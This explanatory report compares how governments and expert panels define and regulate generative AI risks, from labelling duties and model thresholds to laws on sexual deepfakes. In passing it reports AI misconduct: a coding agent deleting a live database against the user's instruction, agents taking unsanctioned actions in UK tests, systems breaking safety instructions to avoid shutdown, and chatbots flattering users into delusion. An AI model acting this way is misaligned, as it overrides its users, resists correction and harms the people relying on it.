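# International consensus on the risks of today's generative AI and on the measures against them

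## Generative AI, the rules made for it, and what counts as agreement between states

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. The American company OpenAI brought it to the general public with the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and since 2023 many governments have written rules, guidance and declarations about it. Many of these texts use similar wording, but it is harder to establish whether the governments agree in substance. Rules can apply to different parts of an AI product, and the same sentence can have very different effects in a law and in a declaration.

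### Models and systems

A generative AI product is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called the architecture. Developers find the parameters through training. To train a language model, they have it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word in enormous amounts of text, and they adjust the parameters slightly after each wrong guess. The finished model writes by predicting one fragment after another. Developers commonly train image models to remove noise from pictures. Such a model can then start from pure noise and produce a picture that fits a written description. Developers then use examples and ratings of good answers to shape how the model responds, including which requests it refuses.

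Most generative AI now runs on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. The legal term comes from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. *Recital 99*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the law's articles, gives large generative models as the typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

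Under *Recital 97* of the AI Act, an AI model becomes an AI system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar distinction, based on a screening of 896 academic papers and a review of more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It defines the model as the architecture and trained parameters, and the system as the model plus additional components, including the interface that handles requests and answers. A separate filter that blocks certain answers would then belong to the system, while a refusal that developers trained into the parameters would belong to the model. The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes the view that an AI agent, a product that uses software tools to carry out tasks for a user, is normally a system too, because it usually has some kind of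 interface.

Legal duties follow this distinction between model and system. The company that builds a model or system and puts it on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses someone else's model or system in its own product or work is a deployer. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the system had drawn out the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, and allowed the service back after OpenAI added disclosures. These changed the service but may have left the personal data in the model.

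### One model in many countries

Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the rules of places that host no frontier developer. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also train general-purpose models, but with less computing power than the paper's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In the paper's account, risks cross borders because a model acquires its capabilities in training and every system built on it inherits them. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning. The developer determines both, so the model has the same capability in Nigeria and Peru, whose governments must deal with it but can neither license nor tax the developer.

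However, the same capability can do different amounts of damage in different settings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an expert programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, traces risk to the tools and permissions around a model as well as to the model itself. One of its cases is a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform responded by separating development databases from live ones, which changed the system but not the model.

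A government that cannot regulate the model itself can therefore still regulate what surrounds it. It can also demand documentation, but this gives it less influence than it might seem. Schwab and colleagues report from the literature that a provider can keep the model identical in all markets and, at little extra cost, supply full documentation in Europe and the bare minimum elsewhere.

### The kinds of legal text

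The duty to label AI-made content appears in several kinds of legal text. One is the statute, a law that a legislature passes, such as the AI Act. Article 50(2) of that act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for smaller companies.

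Secondary rules, which a ministry or regulator makes under powers granted by statute, are also binding. Chinese regulators issued measures on labelling in March 2025. A mandatory national standard, in force since 1 September 2025, sets out the procedures in detail, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law. It creates no new duties, but a company that ignores it takes a risk. The Commission issued guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists them among a series of such documents. A voluntary code gives more practical detail but applies only to those who sign it. More than 180 organisations had signed the EU's code on the transparency duties by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

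The other two kinds, summit declarations and treaties, are international. Governments use declarations to record their shared views, as 28 countries and the EU did at Bletchley in 2023. A treaty creates duties under international law for the states that ratify it. The only one on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024.

Statutes, secondary rules and treaties are binding law, which creates enforceable duties. Guidance, codes and declarations are soft law. The two are often used together. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, for example, can use a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. But, as Schwab and colleagues point out, following the code does not in itself fulfil the duty to comply. Only harmonised European standards give a provider a legal presumption of conformity, and none exists yet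 for these models.

Bills belong to neither group, but they are easy to mistake for law. Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample of twenty, but those duties are not binding until the legislatures pass them.

### Where the main jurisdictions stand in December 2026

*Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), from Stanford's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies, places governments on a spectrum from the largely hands-off United States to China's command-and-control regulation. The EU is in between, with regulators and companies working out the rules in dialogue. The spectrum is still a fair first guide, but several governments have changed their approach since.

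The EU and South Korea have general AI statutes with binding duties for providers. The EU has enforced its transparency duties and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and this ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). South Korea's Framework Act, or AI Basic Act, entered into force in January 2026 and, together with its Enforcement Decree, requires AI businesses to assess and manage risks. Japan's AI statute is meant to promote the technology, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese law on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or incident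 reporting, the four areas they mapped.

China regulates through targeted rules on generative services, labelling, human-like companions and agents, which build on its existing laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In 2026 the authorities turned from writing rules to active supervision, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Providers file or register services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. The Cyberspace Administration of China's announcement of the latest filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. The registered applications directly call a model already on file, so Chinese regulators, too, treat a model and a product built on it differently.

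The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but it has memoranda on how government agencies use and oversee AI, and a standards initiative for AI agents. US states have acted separately. California's Senate Bill 53, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and carries penalties (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

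India and Brazil have binding rules for particular actors. Under India's 2026 rules, online intermediaries such as platforms lose their legal protection for users' content if they fail to act on certain material. Brazil's general AI bill was still before the legislature at the end of July 2026, after more than three years, but binding resolutions already cover synthetic material in election campaigns and the courts' own use of generative AI. The United Kingdom puts most of its duties on public authorities. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but no British law requires developers to undergo the tests.

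### Convergence, consensus and agreement

Rules that states made separately can come to resemble each other, which is called convergence. This can happen simply because states copy from the same source. Sun and colleagues traced most regulatory definitions of AI to a small number of sources, above all the frameworks of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Two governments that copy the same definition, along with its ambiguities, end up with similar laws even if they have never discussed the subject with each other.

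States have a consensus when they hold the same view and say so, without making commitments to each other. They have an agreement when they make such commitments in a text, whether binding or non-binding. A non-binding text still counts as an agreement because a government that breaks it has broken its word to another government, even if no court can enforce it.

The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules illustrates why the difference between convergence and agreement matters. European lawmakers postponed them by amending their own law. A government elsewhere that had written similar rules, perhaps expecting to move in step with Europe, had no promise from the EU that it would keep to the original timetable. Convergence can end whenever one legislature changes its law.

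An agreement also does not guarantee that states will do anything new. It may repeat what their laws already require, or not address the matter at all. Eight jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's convention, but doing so gave them no duties specific to general-purpose AI. Comparing national laws can therefore establish convergence, but establishing agreement between states takes other evidence, such as joint statements and signed commitments.

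### Existing risks and forecasts

An existing risk comes from systems already in use, and recorded harm or tests of those systems provide evidence of it. A forecast concerns systems not yet built or effects not yet observed. The OECD similarly distinguishes an incident, in which harm has occurred, from a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The OECD's monitor holds roughly 2,700 incidents and hazards for 2024 and 4,600 for 2025, and it passed the 2025 figure in the first eight months of 2026, according to the World Internet Conference. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection, has 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Much of the gap is probably because the OECD's software gathers and sorts media reports automatically and includes hazards. More attention from journalists would also raise the OECD's count, even if the amount of harm stayed level. These collections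 can establish that certain harms, such as deepfake fraud, happen repeatedly, but they are a poor guide to how often.

A recorded harm may also not have been caused by AI. The World Internet Conference uses two studies as evidence of risk, but only the second isolates AI's effect. In the first, the Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. It could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. The second was an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students. Those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better in practice, but once they lost access they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never had it.

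A single phrase can cover both an existing risk and a forecast, and "loss of control" is the clearest example. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Those events are evidence about existing systems. The claim that a future superintelligence would escape human control altogether is a forecast that no test of a current model can settle. Two governments could both list loss of control among their concerns and mean different risks.

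### Four tests of agreement on a risk

States can agree on a risk more or less completely, and four tests separate the degrees:

1. Naming: the states mention the risk in their official texts.
2. Meaning: they have the same thing in mind, so that they would sort the same cases in and out.
3. Measure: they respond with the same kind of action, and ask it of the same kind of actor.
4. Force: the measure has the same legal standing, so that a company which ignores it faces comparable consequences.

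The first test requires only a word search. The second depends on definitions and examples, the third on who has to do what, and the fourth on the type of legal text and the penalty. The fourth test covers only the law as written. There is far less evidence about how often authorities enforce it.

Suppose three states, Ardia, Belmar and Corvia, adopt the same sentence: "Harmful AI-generated content must be labelled." All three pass the first test. But Ardia's lawmakers were thinking of fraud, and Belmar's were thinking of political dissent, which their government considers harmful in itself. Corvia's lawmakers hold that any synthetic image harms public trust, whatever it depicts, and did not think about sound or text. These differences appear when officials have to decide whether particular content must be labelled.

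| AI-made content | Ardia | Belmar | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice of a bank employee asking for a password | Label | No label | No label |
| Cartoon mocking the president | No label | Label | Label |
| Picture of a sunset on a greeting card | No label | No label | Label |
| Fake photograph of a protest, used to collect money for a campaign that does not exist | Label | Label | Label |

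The three states stop agreeing at the second test. The only content all three would label is an image that is both fraudulent and dissenting, as in the last row. This overlap is much smaller than the shared sentence suggests, and it leaves out the cloned voice, which most people in all three countries would probably want covered.

Negotiators could fix the meaning by adding a definition, so that all three states apply the sentence to fraudulent images, sound and text. The word "labelled" would still have to pass the third test. Ardia wants whoever publishes the content to add a visible warning, so that the victim sees it. Belmar wants a hidden code that identifies the user to the police. Corvia wants the model's provider to embed a machine-readable mark that indicates only that the content is synthetic. These are three different measures, and Belmar's would endanger people whom the other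 two states don't want to expose.

If the negotiators settle on Corvia's mark, the fourth test remains. Ardia requires the mark by statute and fines violators. Belmar makes it a condition of the licence that every AI service needs, and Corvia puts it in a voluntary code. A provider that ignores the mark is fined in Ardia, loses its market in Belmar, and receives only a letter of disapproval in Corvia.

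How the three states adopted the sentence also matters. If their legislatures passed it separately, their laws would converge, at least in wording. If their ministers read it out together at a summit, an observer would report a consensus, although the sentence originally expressed no shared view. If they signed it as a treaty, they would have an agreement, but a dispute would soon follow. Ardia would accuse Belmar of leaving cloned voices unlabelled, and Belmar would reply that it had kept its word, which would be correct on its own reading of the sentence.

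States that fail the second test can still cooperate if they want the same measure for different reasons. A common technical format for marking synthetic content could serve one government worried about fraud and another worried about elections, without either having to persuade the other. This works best for measures that carry little information beyond their stated purpose. It doesn't work for something like Belmar's code, because the reason for adopting the code determines its contents.

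Article 50(2) of the AI Act shows how drafters can avoid Ardia's and Belmar's problem. The duty falls on the provider and covers synthetic audio, images, video and text, with exceptions for standard editing and some uses in criminal investigation. It does not use the word "harmful". Another government can read it and know fairly precisely what it would be agreeing to.

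## What comparisons of laws and expert assessments have found

Researchers have compared official texts on AI in enough detail to apply some of these tests, but each of the three most useful comparisons has gaps in coverage. One covers the EU, the United States and China, another covers only the United States and China, and the largest covers twenty jurisdictions but neither of those two countries. They also count different things (categories of risk, quotations and legal provisions), so their percentages are not comparable. Two large groups of scientists have also assessed the risks with government backing. Their reports provide evidence about AI, but only indirect evidence of what states think of it.

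### Which risks three governments named in 2024

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng and colleagues (2024), gives the longest list of officially recognised risks. They read eight government policies and sixteen company policies line by line and noted every risk the texts explicitly mentioned. The government texts were the AI Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, five Chinese regulations and standards, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which instructed US federal agencies to take 150 actions. The company policies came from nine developers of large models and set out what users may not do with the models. The researchers chose this kind of policy because it is the closest equivalent to a legal prohibition.

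They then sorted the risks from the bottom up, and did so by hand because a language model might have invented some. The lowest level has 314 categories, which form 45 groups, and these form 16 larger ones. The top level has four broad areas: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and risks to legal and other rights.

The authors compare governments mainly at the level of the 45 groups. The EU's texts mention 23 of them and China's also 23. For the US order, the paper gives 20 in one place and 16 in another. It is also inconsistent about the overlap, which it puts at seven groups before listing ten:

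- automated decision-making
- unsafe autonomous operation of systems
- advice in heavily regulated fields, such as law and medicine
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- breaches of privacy
- misuse of sensitive data
- discrimination
- other unlawful activities

On either count, the three governments shared fewer than a quarter of the 45 groups. Only the US order mentioned harm to workers, such as worse jobs and undue surveillance. Only China's rules mentioned the disruption of social order, and only the EU's mentioned systems that exploit people's age, disability or social situation.

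This is mostly evidence for the naming test, although some of it bears on meaning. On automated decisions, for example, all three governments specify biased algorithms, missing human oversight and wrong decisions. But a shared heading can hide differences. In the company policies, the group "harassment" contains eleven detailed categories, from threats to trolling, and no company mentions more than six, so two companies could both forbid harassment and mean largely different conduct. The coding also rephrased similar risks in common terms, which may have made the texts look more alike than they are.

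A binding law can mention a risk without requiring anyone to act on it. The EU's total of 23 risks includes those mentioned in the recitals, which create no duties. The count falls to seven when it is limited to risks that came with mandatory requirements in the AI Act.

A longer list of risks does not always mean better protection, either. The two Chinese companies in the study, DeepSeek and Baidu, covered more than 90% of the risks in China's 2023 measures on generative AI services. In the authors' view, some of what Chinese regulators ask of companies, such as preventing "subverting state power", amounts to censorship. If more governments adopted such a category, the list of shared risks would grow in a way that most democracies would not welcome.

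Zeng and colleagues finished their comparison in mid-2024, before the AI Act entered into force. Their only evidence for the United States is the Biden order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Their list of shared risks therefore records what three governments named in 2024.

### What the United States and China meant by the same words

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original and extracted 430 quotations, which they labelled by risk, by measure or by both. Two authors then independently graded how far the countries overlapped on each topic and settled their disagreements by discussion.

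A strong grade for overlap meant that most or all of the material showed the same understanding on both sides. A moderate grade meant that the understandings overlapped but differed in important ways. A weak grade meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or a different emphasis. Two countries could therefore both worry about a risk and still receive a weak grade.

| Overlap | Risks | Measures |
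|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Bias and discrimination; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; lack of robustness; models whose workings are hard to interpret or explain | Evaluations of models; adversarial testing; external audits; watermarks; licensing and registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

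Reliability here means that a system works as required in the conditions it was built for, and robustness means that it also works in unexpected ones. In adversarial testing, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The paper also discusses creating new rules and institutions as an area of moderate overlap, although its summary omits this area.

US and Chinese documents overlap in fairly concrete ways on transparency and reliability. NIST, the US standards agency, defines transparency as the extent to which users can get information about a system and its outputs. A Chinese safety standard requires providers to disclose certain information about their models, and older Chinese rules require them to explain how they recommend content. On reliability, both countries' documents cover whether a system does what it should, and the Chinese ones add specific tests. These are matters of ordinary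 product quality, so the two governments can agree on them without settling any political dispute. The paper therefore recommends talks on technical standards for commercial product safety that leave out national security.

Dangerous capabilities received only a moderate grade, and chemical hazards illustrate why. The Biden order addressed how much AI would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could already find on the internet. A benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute classed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American approach requires an evaluator to measure how much the model helps a would-be attacker, while the Chinese benchmark only required checking what the model wrote. Both countries named the risk, but they would have counted different cases as part of it.

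The measures differ in similar ways. American documents favoured outside auditors partly for their independence, while Chinese ones presented them as an option for companies that could not do the assessment themselves. For registration, the Biden order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whereas China required services that could shape public opinion or mobilise society to file their algorithms. The study's results can therefore be used for part of the measure test but not for the force test, because the study counts quotations from regulations, scholars' draft laws and company white papers alike.

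The mix of sources is a further weakness. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations, while the executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American ones, so to some extent the study compares Chinese companies with the US government. The study includes companies because they influence policy and their documents give some insight into how regulations work in practice, but a Tencent white paper is not a statement of Chinese policy. The study also lacks a formal measure of how consistently different researchers applied the labels.

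The two studies seem to contradict each other on privacy. Zeng and colleagues found that the United States and China both named it as a risk and even specified some of the same problems, such as data breaches. Siddiqui and colleagues graded the overlap on privacy as weak, the only risk to get that grade. Both results can be correct, since governments can name the same risk but understand it differently. However, the weak grade is poor evidence that the two countries disagree about privacy. Siddiqui and colleagues give no reasons for it, because they discuss only the topics with strong or moderate overlap. They also left out China's Personal Information Protection Law because it is not specifically about AI, and they acknowledge that they may have missed similarities in laws of this kind.

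The researchers completed their analysis before Trump rescinded the Biden order, which affects some grades more than others. The strong grades for transparency and reliability rely on NIST's risk management framework, a voluntary document from January 2023 that did not depend on the order. The strong grades for measures are affected much more, because the American instructions to consult experts, companies and the public, and to use AI to find software vulnerabilities, came largely from the order. The moderate grades for registration and adversarial testing also relied on it. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has since reappeared in California's Senate Bill 53, but the study excluded state laws.

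In a note added in early 2025, the authors expected some continuity, especially in American work on international standards, export controls on chips and a limited willingness to talk to China. They also noticed that the new administration avoided the word "safety". This matters little for product reliability, which officials can discuss under another name, but more for measures, where the order had told particular agencies what to do. The grades for measures describe the Biden administration's position in 2024, not American policy today.

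### Twenty jurisdictions with similar subjects and unequal laws

Evidence on legal force is newer and covers the rest of the world better. Schwab and colleagues searched for rules on general-purpose AI between 8 June and 30 July 2026 in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions. These are France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; and Australia. They found 101 relevant instruments, including laws, guidance, strategies and bills. From these they extracted 382 provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions or incident reporting. A provision was usually one section of a text.

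A language model proposed most of the passages and their classifications. A researcher then checked each one against the original, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The collection includes only instruments that define general-purpose AI or one of its kinds, such as generative AI, or that respond to risks specific to it. It therefore omits general laws on privacy or discrimination, even those that greatly affect AI companies. It also omits defence and national security, where many of the rules are secret.

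The researchers recorded missing rules as carefully as existing ones. In most surveys, a blank can mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked for one. Here, they searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators, using the same set of terms everywhere, in the languages of the sources. They then gave their report on the jurisdiction to an outside expert, and recorded a "confirmed absence" only if the expert identified nothing further. If they could not complete the search, they marked the coverage as uncertain until someone resolved it.

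South Africa has a confirmed absence in all four areas. In April 2026, the government withdrew the only document that might have counted, a draft national AI policy. A confirmed absence is weaker evidence than a confirmed provision, because a reader can check a provision in the text of the law, while a more thorough search could overturn an absence. An absence also depends on the dataset's thresholds. For example, a duty to report near misses that harmed nobody did not count as incident reporting. The dataset's total of 205 confirmed absences is not a count of countries' gaps, since twenty jurisdictions and four areas could produce at most 80.

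These jurisdictions address similar subjects, but their provisions differ greatly in legal force. All but South Africa have a provision in at least one of the four areas, and fifteen or sixteen (the paper gives both figures) have provisions in at least three. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and more than half of those are in the EU (26) and Brazil (18).

Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The paper names nine: Chile, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Switzerland. The tenth appears to be the United Arab Emirates, whose only two binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. EU law applies directly in France and Germany, however, so companies there still face binding rules.

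Even the similarity of subjects rests partly on provisions that are not binding law. Chile and Nigeria are in the collection only because of bills that their legislatures have not passed. Many other provisions are recommendations or plans. A government counts as covering testing whether it announces a future testing programme in a strategy or already fines companies for not testing.

The number of documents is a poor guide to how much a government demands. The United Kingdom has 16 instruments containing 44 provisions, 12 of which are binding provisions. All 12 are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Brazil has 18 binding provisions in three instruments in force. Peru has very little on general-purpose AI, but what it has includes a binding criminal statute.

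Legal form is not a perfect guide either. An expert on Japan said that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", because they can lose government business if they ignore it. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that disregards the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it. These examples come from a few interviews and reviews, so they can't establish how common such compliance is, but they make it unsafe to assume that companies ignore the other 78% of provisions.

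Definitions are a separate problem, since only 42 of the 101 instruments define general-purpose AI or one of its kinds, and only five of the twenty binding instruments do. The EU and South Korea both single out especially powerful models in law, but they use different criteria. If a company trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, EU law presumes that the model carries systemic risk because it exceeds the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, although the provider can argue otherwise. South Korea's strictest category does not cover the same model, because its threshold is 10<sup>26</sup>, with two further conditions.

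Schwab and colleagues provide evidence on all four tests, but it is strongest on force. On the measure test, rules usually apply to companies that use or distribute AI rather than those that build the models. This holds for prohibitions, testing and reporting.

The study's design could have produced some of these results. The authors took their definitions and thresholds from the EU, the OECD and the G7, which may be one reason why the EU covers their framework best. They chose the jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so the 22% is not a global estimate. They also gave minor recommendations the same weight as central duties in that figure. But the main pattern held, and became somewhat clearer, when they removed the twelve instruments that defined only generative AI.

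### What scientists agree on

Expert assessments address whether governments are worried about the right things, which comparisons of legal texts cannot establish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, led the more than 100 experts who worked on it. The states at the 2023 Bletchley summit gave the report series its mandate, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The British government commissioned the report, and a team within the UK AI Security Institute supported the work, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

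The International AI Safety Report 2026, published on 3 February, makes no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* points out. It does give advice on managing risk, such as combining several safeguards and testing models for dangerous abilities, but it does not say which of these steps a law should require or who should have to take them.

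AI Governance Tracker's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists loss of control, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy among the risks. The experts judged that the systems of the time could not yet escape human control altogether, but were improving in relevant abilities. They made this judgement five months before the UK institute recorded its nineteen events with AI agents. The experts found no effect on total employment, but falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. They also reported that economists disagree considerably about how many jobs AI will eventually replace.

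The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the broader of the two assessments. The UN General Assembly established the panel in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and include two scientists each from the United States and China, and one each from Russia and Iran. The preliminary report concentrates on some of the most pressing risks and does not claim to be complete. The United Nations (2026) announced at its release on 1 July that the panel's first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

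The panel largely separates existing harm from what may come. Among existing risks it counts:

- AI-made child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes
- chatbots that flatter users and confirm their delusions, in some cases before a death
- persuasive content that makes it harder to tell true from false
- criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks
- discrimination and mass surveillance
- growing use of energy and water

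The panel warns that AI could help untrained people carry out serious attacks, that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that a few companies and countries could accumulate too much power. Some of these warnings already have supporting evidence. In laboratory tests, for example, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but any claim that this will lead to a catastrophe is a forecast.

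The panel's members describe their report as a "broad consensus" and add that none of them has to endorse every point. They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous". The disclaimer does not identify the disputed points, so a reader can't assume that all 40 members support any particular sentence. The Bengio report's abstract emphasizes independence rather than unanimity, stating that its contributors held diverse perspectives and had full discretion over the content.

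Some of the evidence conflicts. The UN panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It concludes that institutions may explain the difference. The panel also cautions that most studies come from rich, English-speaking countries. Experts may therefore agree on the findings and still know little about the effects in much of the world.

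The two reports share contributors and draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is unsurprising and is not independent confirmation. Bengio chaired one and, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, co-chairs the panel behind the other. The Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran is an author of both.

### Why experts can agree without their governments

Governments asked for both assessments, nominated advisers for one of them and created a standing body for the other. This is good evidence that many states consider the risks of AI worth investigating together, but it does not show that they accept the results.

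The experts did not need their governments' approval for either report. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, and their report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government. If two Chinese and two American scientists support a finding about loss of control, the Chinese and American governments have not committed to accepting it and remain free to reject it.

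Experts and governments also answer different questions. A scientist can establish that chatbots that flatter their users have harmed some of them. A government has to decide whether to ban such products for children, require safer designs or rely on lawsuits, and who should bear the cost. The UN panel notes that keeping minors away from generative AI altogether would also deprive them of useful educational and health applications. Two governments could accept the same evidence and choose opposite policies because they weigh protection and access differently.

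The comparisons of legal texts support this. Effects on work are prominent in both expert reports, but among the government texts that Zeng and colleagues read, only the rescinded US order mentioned harm to workers. The UN panel discusses AI's environmental damage. Schwab and colleagues found seven provisions that mention environmental harm, in Taiwan, India, Kenya, the United Kingdom and Brazil, but no environmental duty specific to AI in any of the twenty jurisdictions. Their search did not cover rules on reporting the energy used for training, so it may have missed some relevant law, but scientists' concern has evidently not led to comparable duties.

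Expert reports can still help states to agree, especially on what terms mean. Schwab and colleagues, for example, drew partly on the International AI Safety Report to define loss of control in terms of systems that people cannot reliably control, correct, interrupt or shut down. If negotiators used the same wording, they would at least know that they were discussing the same risk. They would still have to agree on a measure against it and on that measure's legal force.

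The United Nations panel describes governments' approaches as fragmented, with some countries' AI laws containing "fundamentally contradictory rules". It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Many of those countries have scientists on the panel or could nominate them to the next one, but scientists on a panel are no substitute for a government's own position.

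## Sexual images, fraud and false information

Governments agree most about synthetic sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. They also agree that fraud is a crime, but not on who should bear the loss. They agree on little about false information beyond the term itself, because they disagree about which speech a state may restrict.

### Sexual images of children and of people who did not consent

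The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) puts the increase over the previous year at 26,385%, which implies only 13 videos in 2024. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category. They also found a web page linking to models that offenders had tuned to reproduce the likeness of 128 named victims. These figures cover only what one charity found, so they don't measure how much material exists. According to the factsheet, offenders also use AI imagery to groom and blackmail children.

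The clearest evidence on sexualised images of adults comes from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women in ordinary photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so some laws would not class many of these pictures as intimate images.

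Governments in several regions reacted within weeks, mostly with powers they already had. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations under their online platform laws, and California's attorney general opened another. X first limited the image tool to paying users (IBTimes UK, *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn*, 2026) and later changed its filters (MyInd, *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns*).

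New legislation followed, although Grok was not the only reason for it. The British government referred to the Grok images when it announced a 48-hour removal duty in February. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not ban "nudification" tools, which undress people in photographs, but the final text did. The European Parliament approved that text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act*. India issued its amended rules on 10 February, but it had published a first draft in October 2025, before the episode. The United States had passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, but the platforms' duties under it began only a year later, so no federal deadline for removal applied to X in January.

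### Who has to act, and how fast

| Jurisdiction | Forbidden | Who must act | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Knowingly publishing real or synthetic intimate images without consent | Platforms that host users' content | 48 hours after a valid request | Prison for people who post; $53,088 per violation for platforms |
| United Kingdom | Creating or sharing such images; making or supplying tools for them | Toolmakers, platforms and search services | 48 hours after a report | Up to 3 years' prison for toolmakers; up to 10% of worldwide revenue for platforms |
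| India | Synthetic content that breaks any law, including obscene content | Platforms and services that offer AI tools | 2 hours for intimate images; 3 hours after an official order | Loss of legal protection for users' content |
| European Union | Marketing AI systems that make such images, or using a system to make them | Providers and deployers | Safeguards before the system goes on the market | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
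| China | Obscene content, whether or not anyone consented | Providers of generative services and platforms | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours | Orders, fines or suspension; prison in serious cases |

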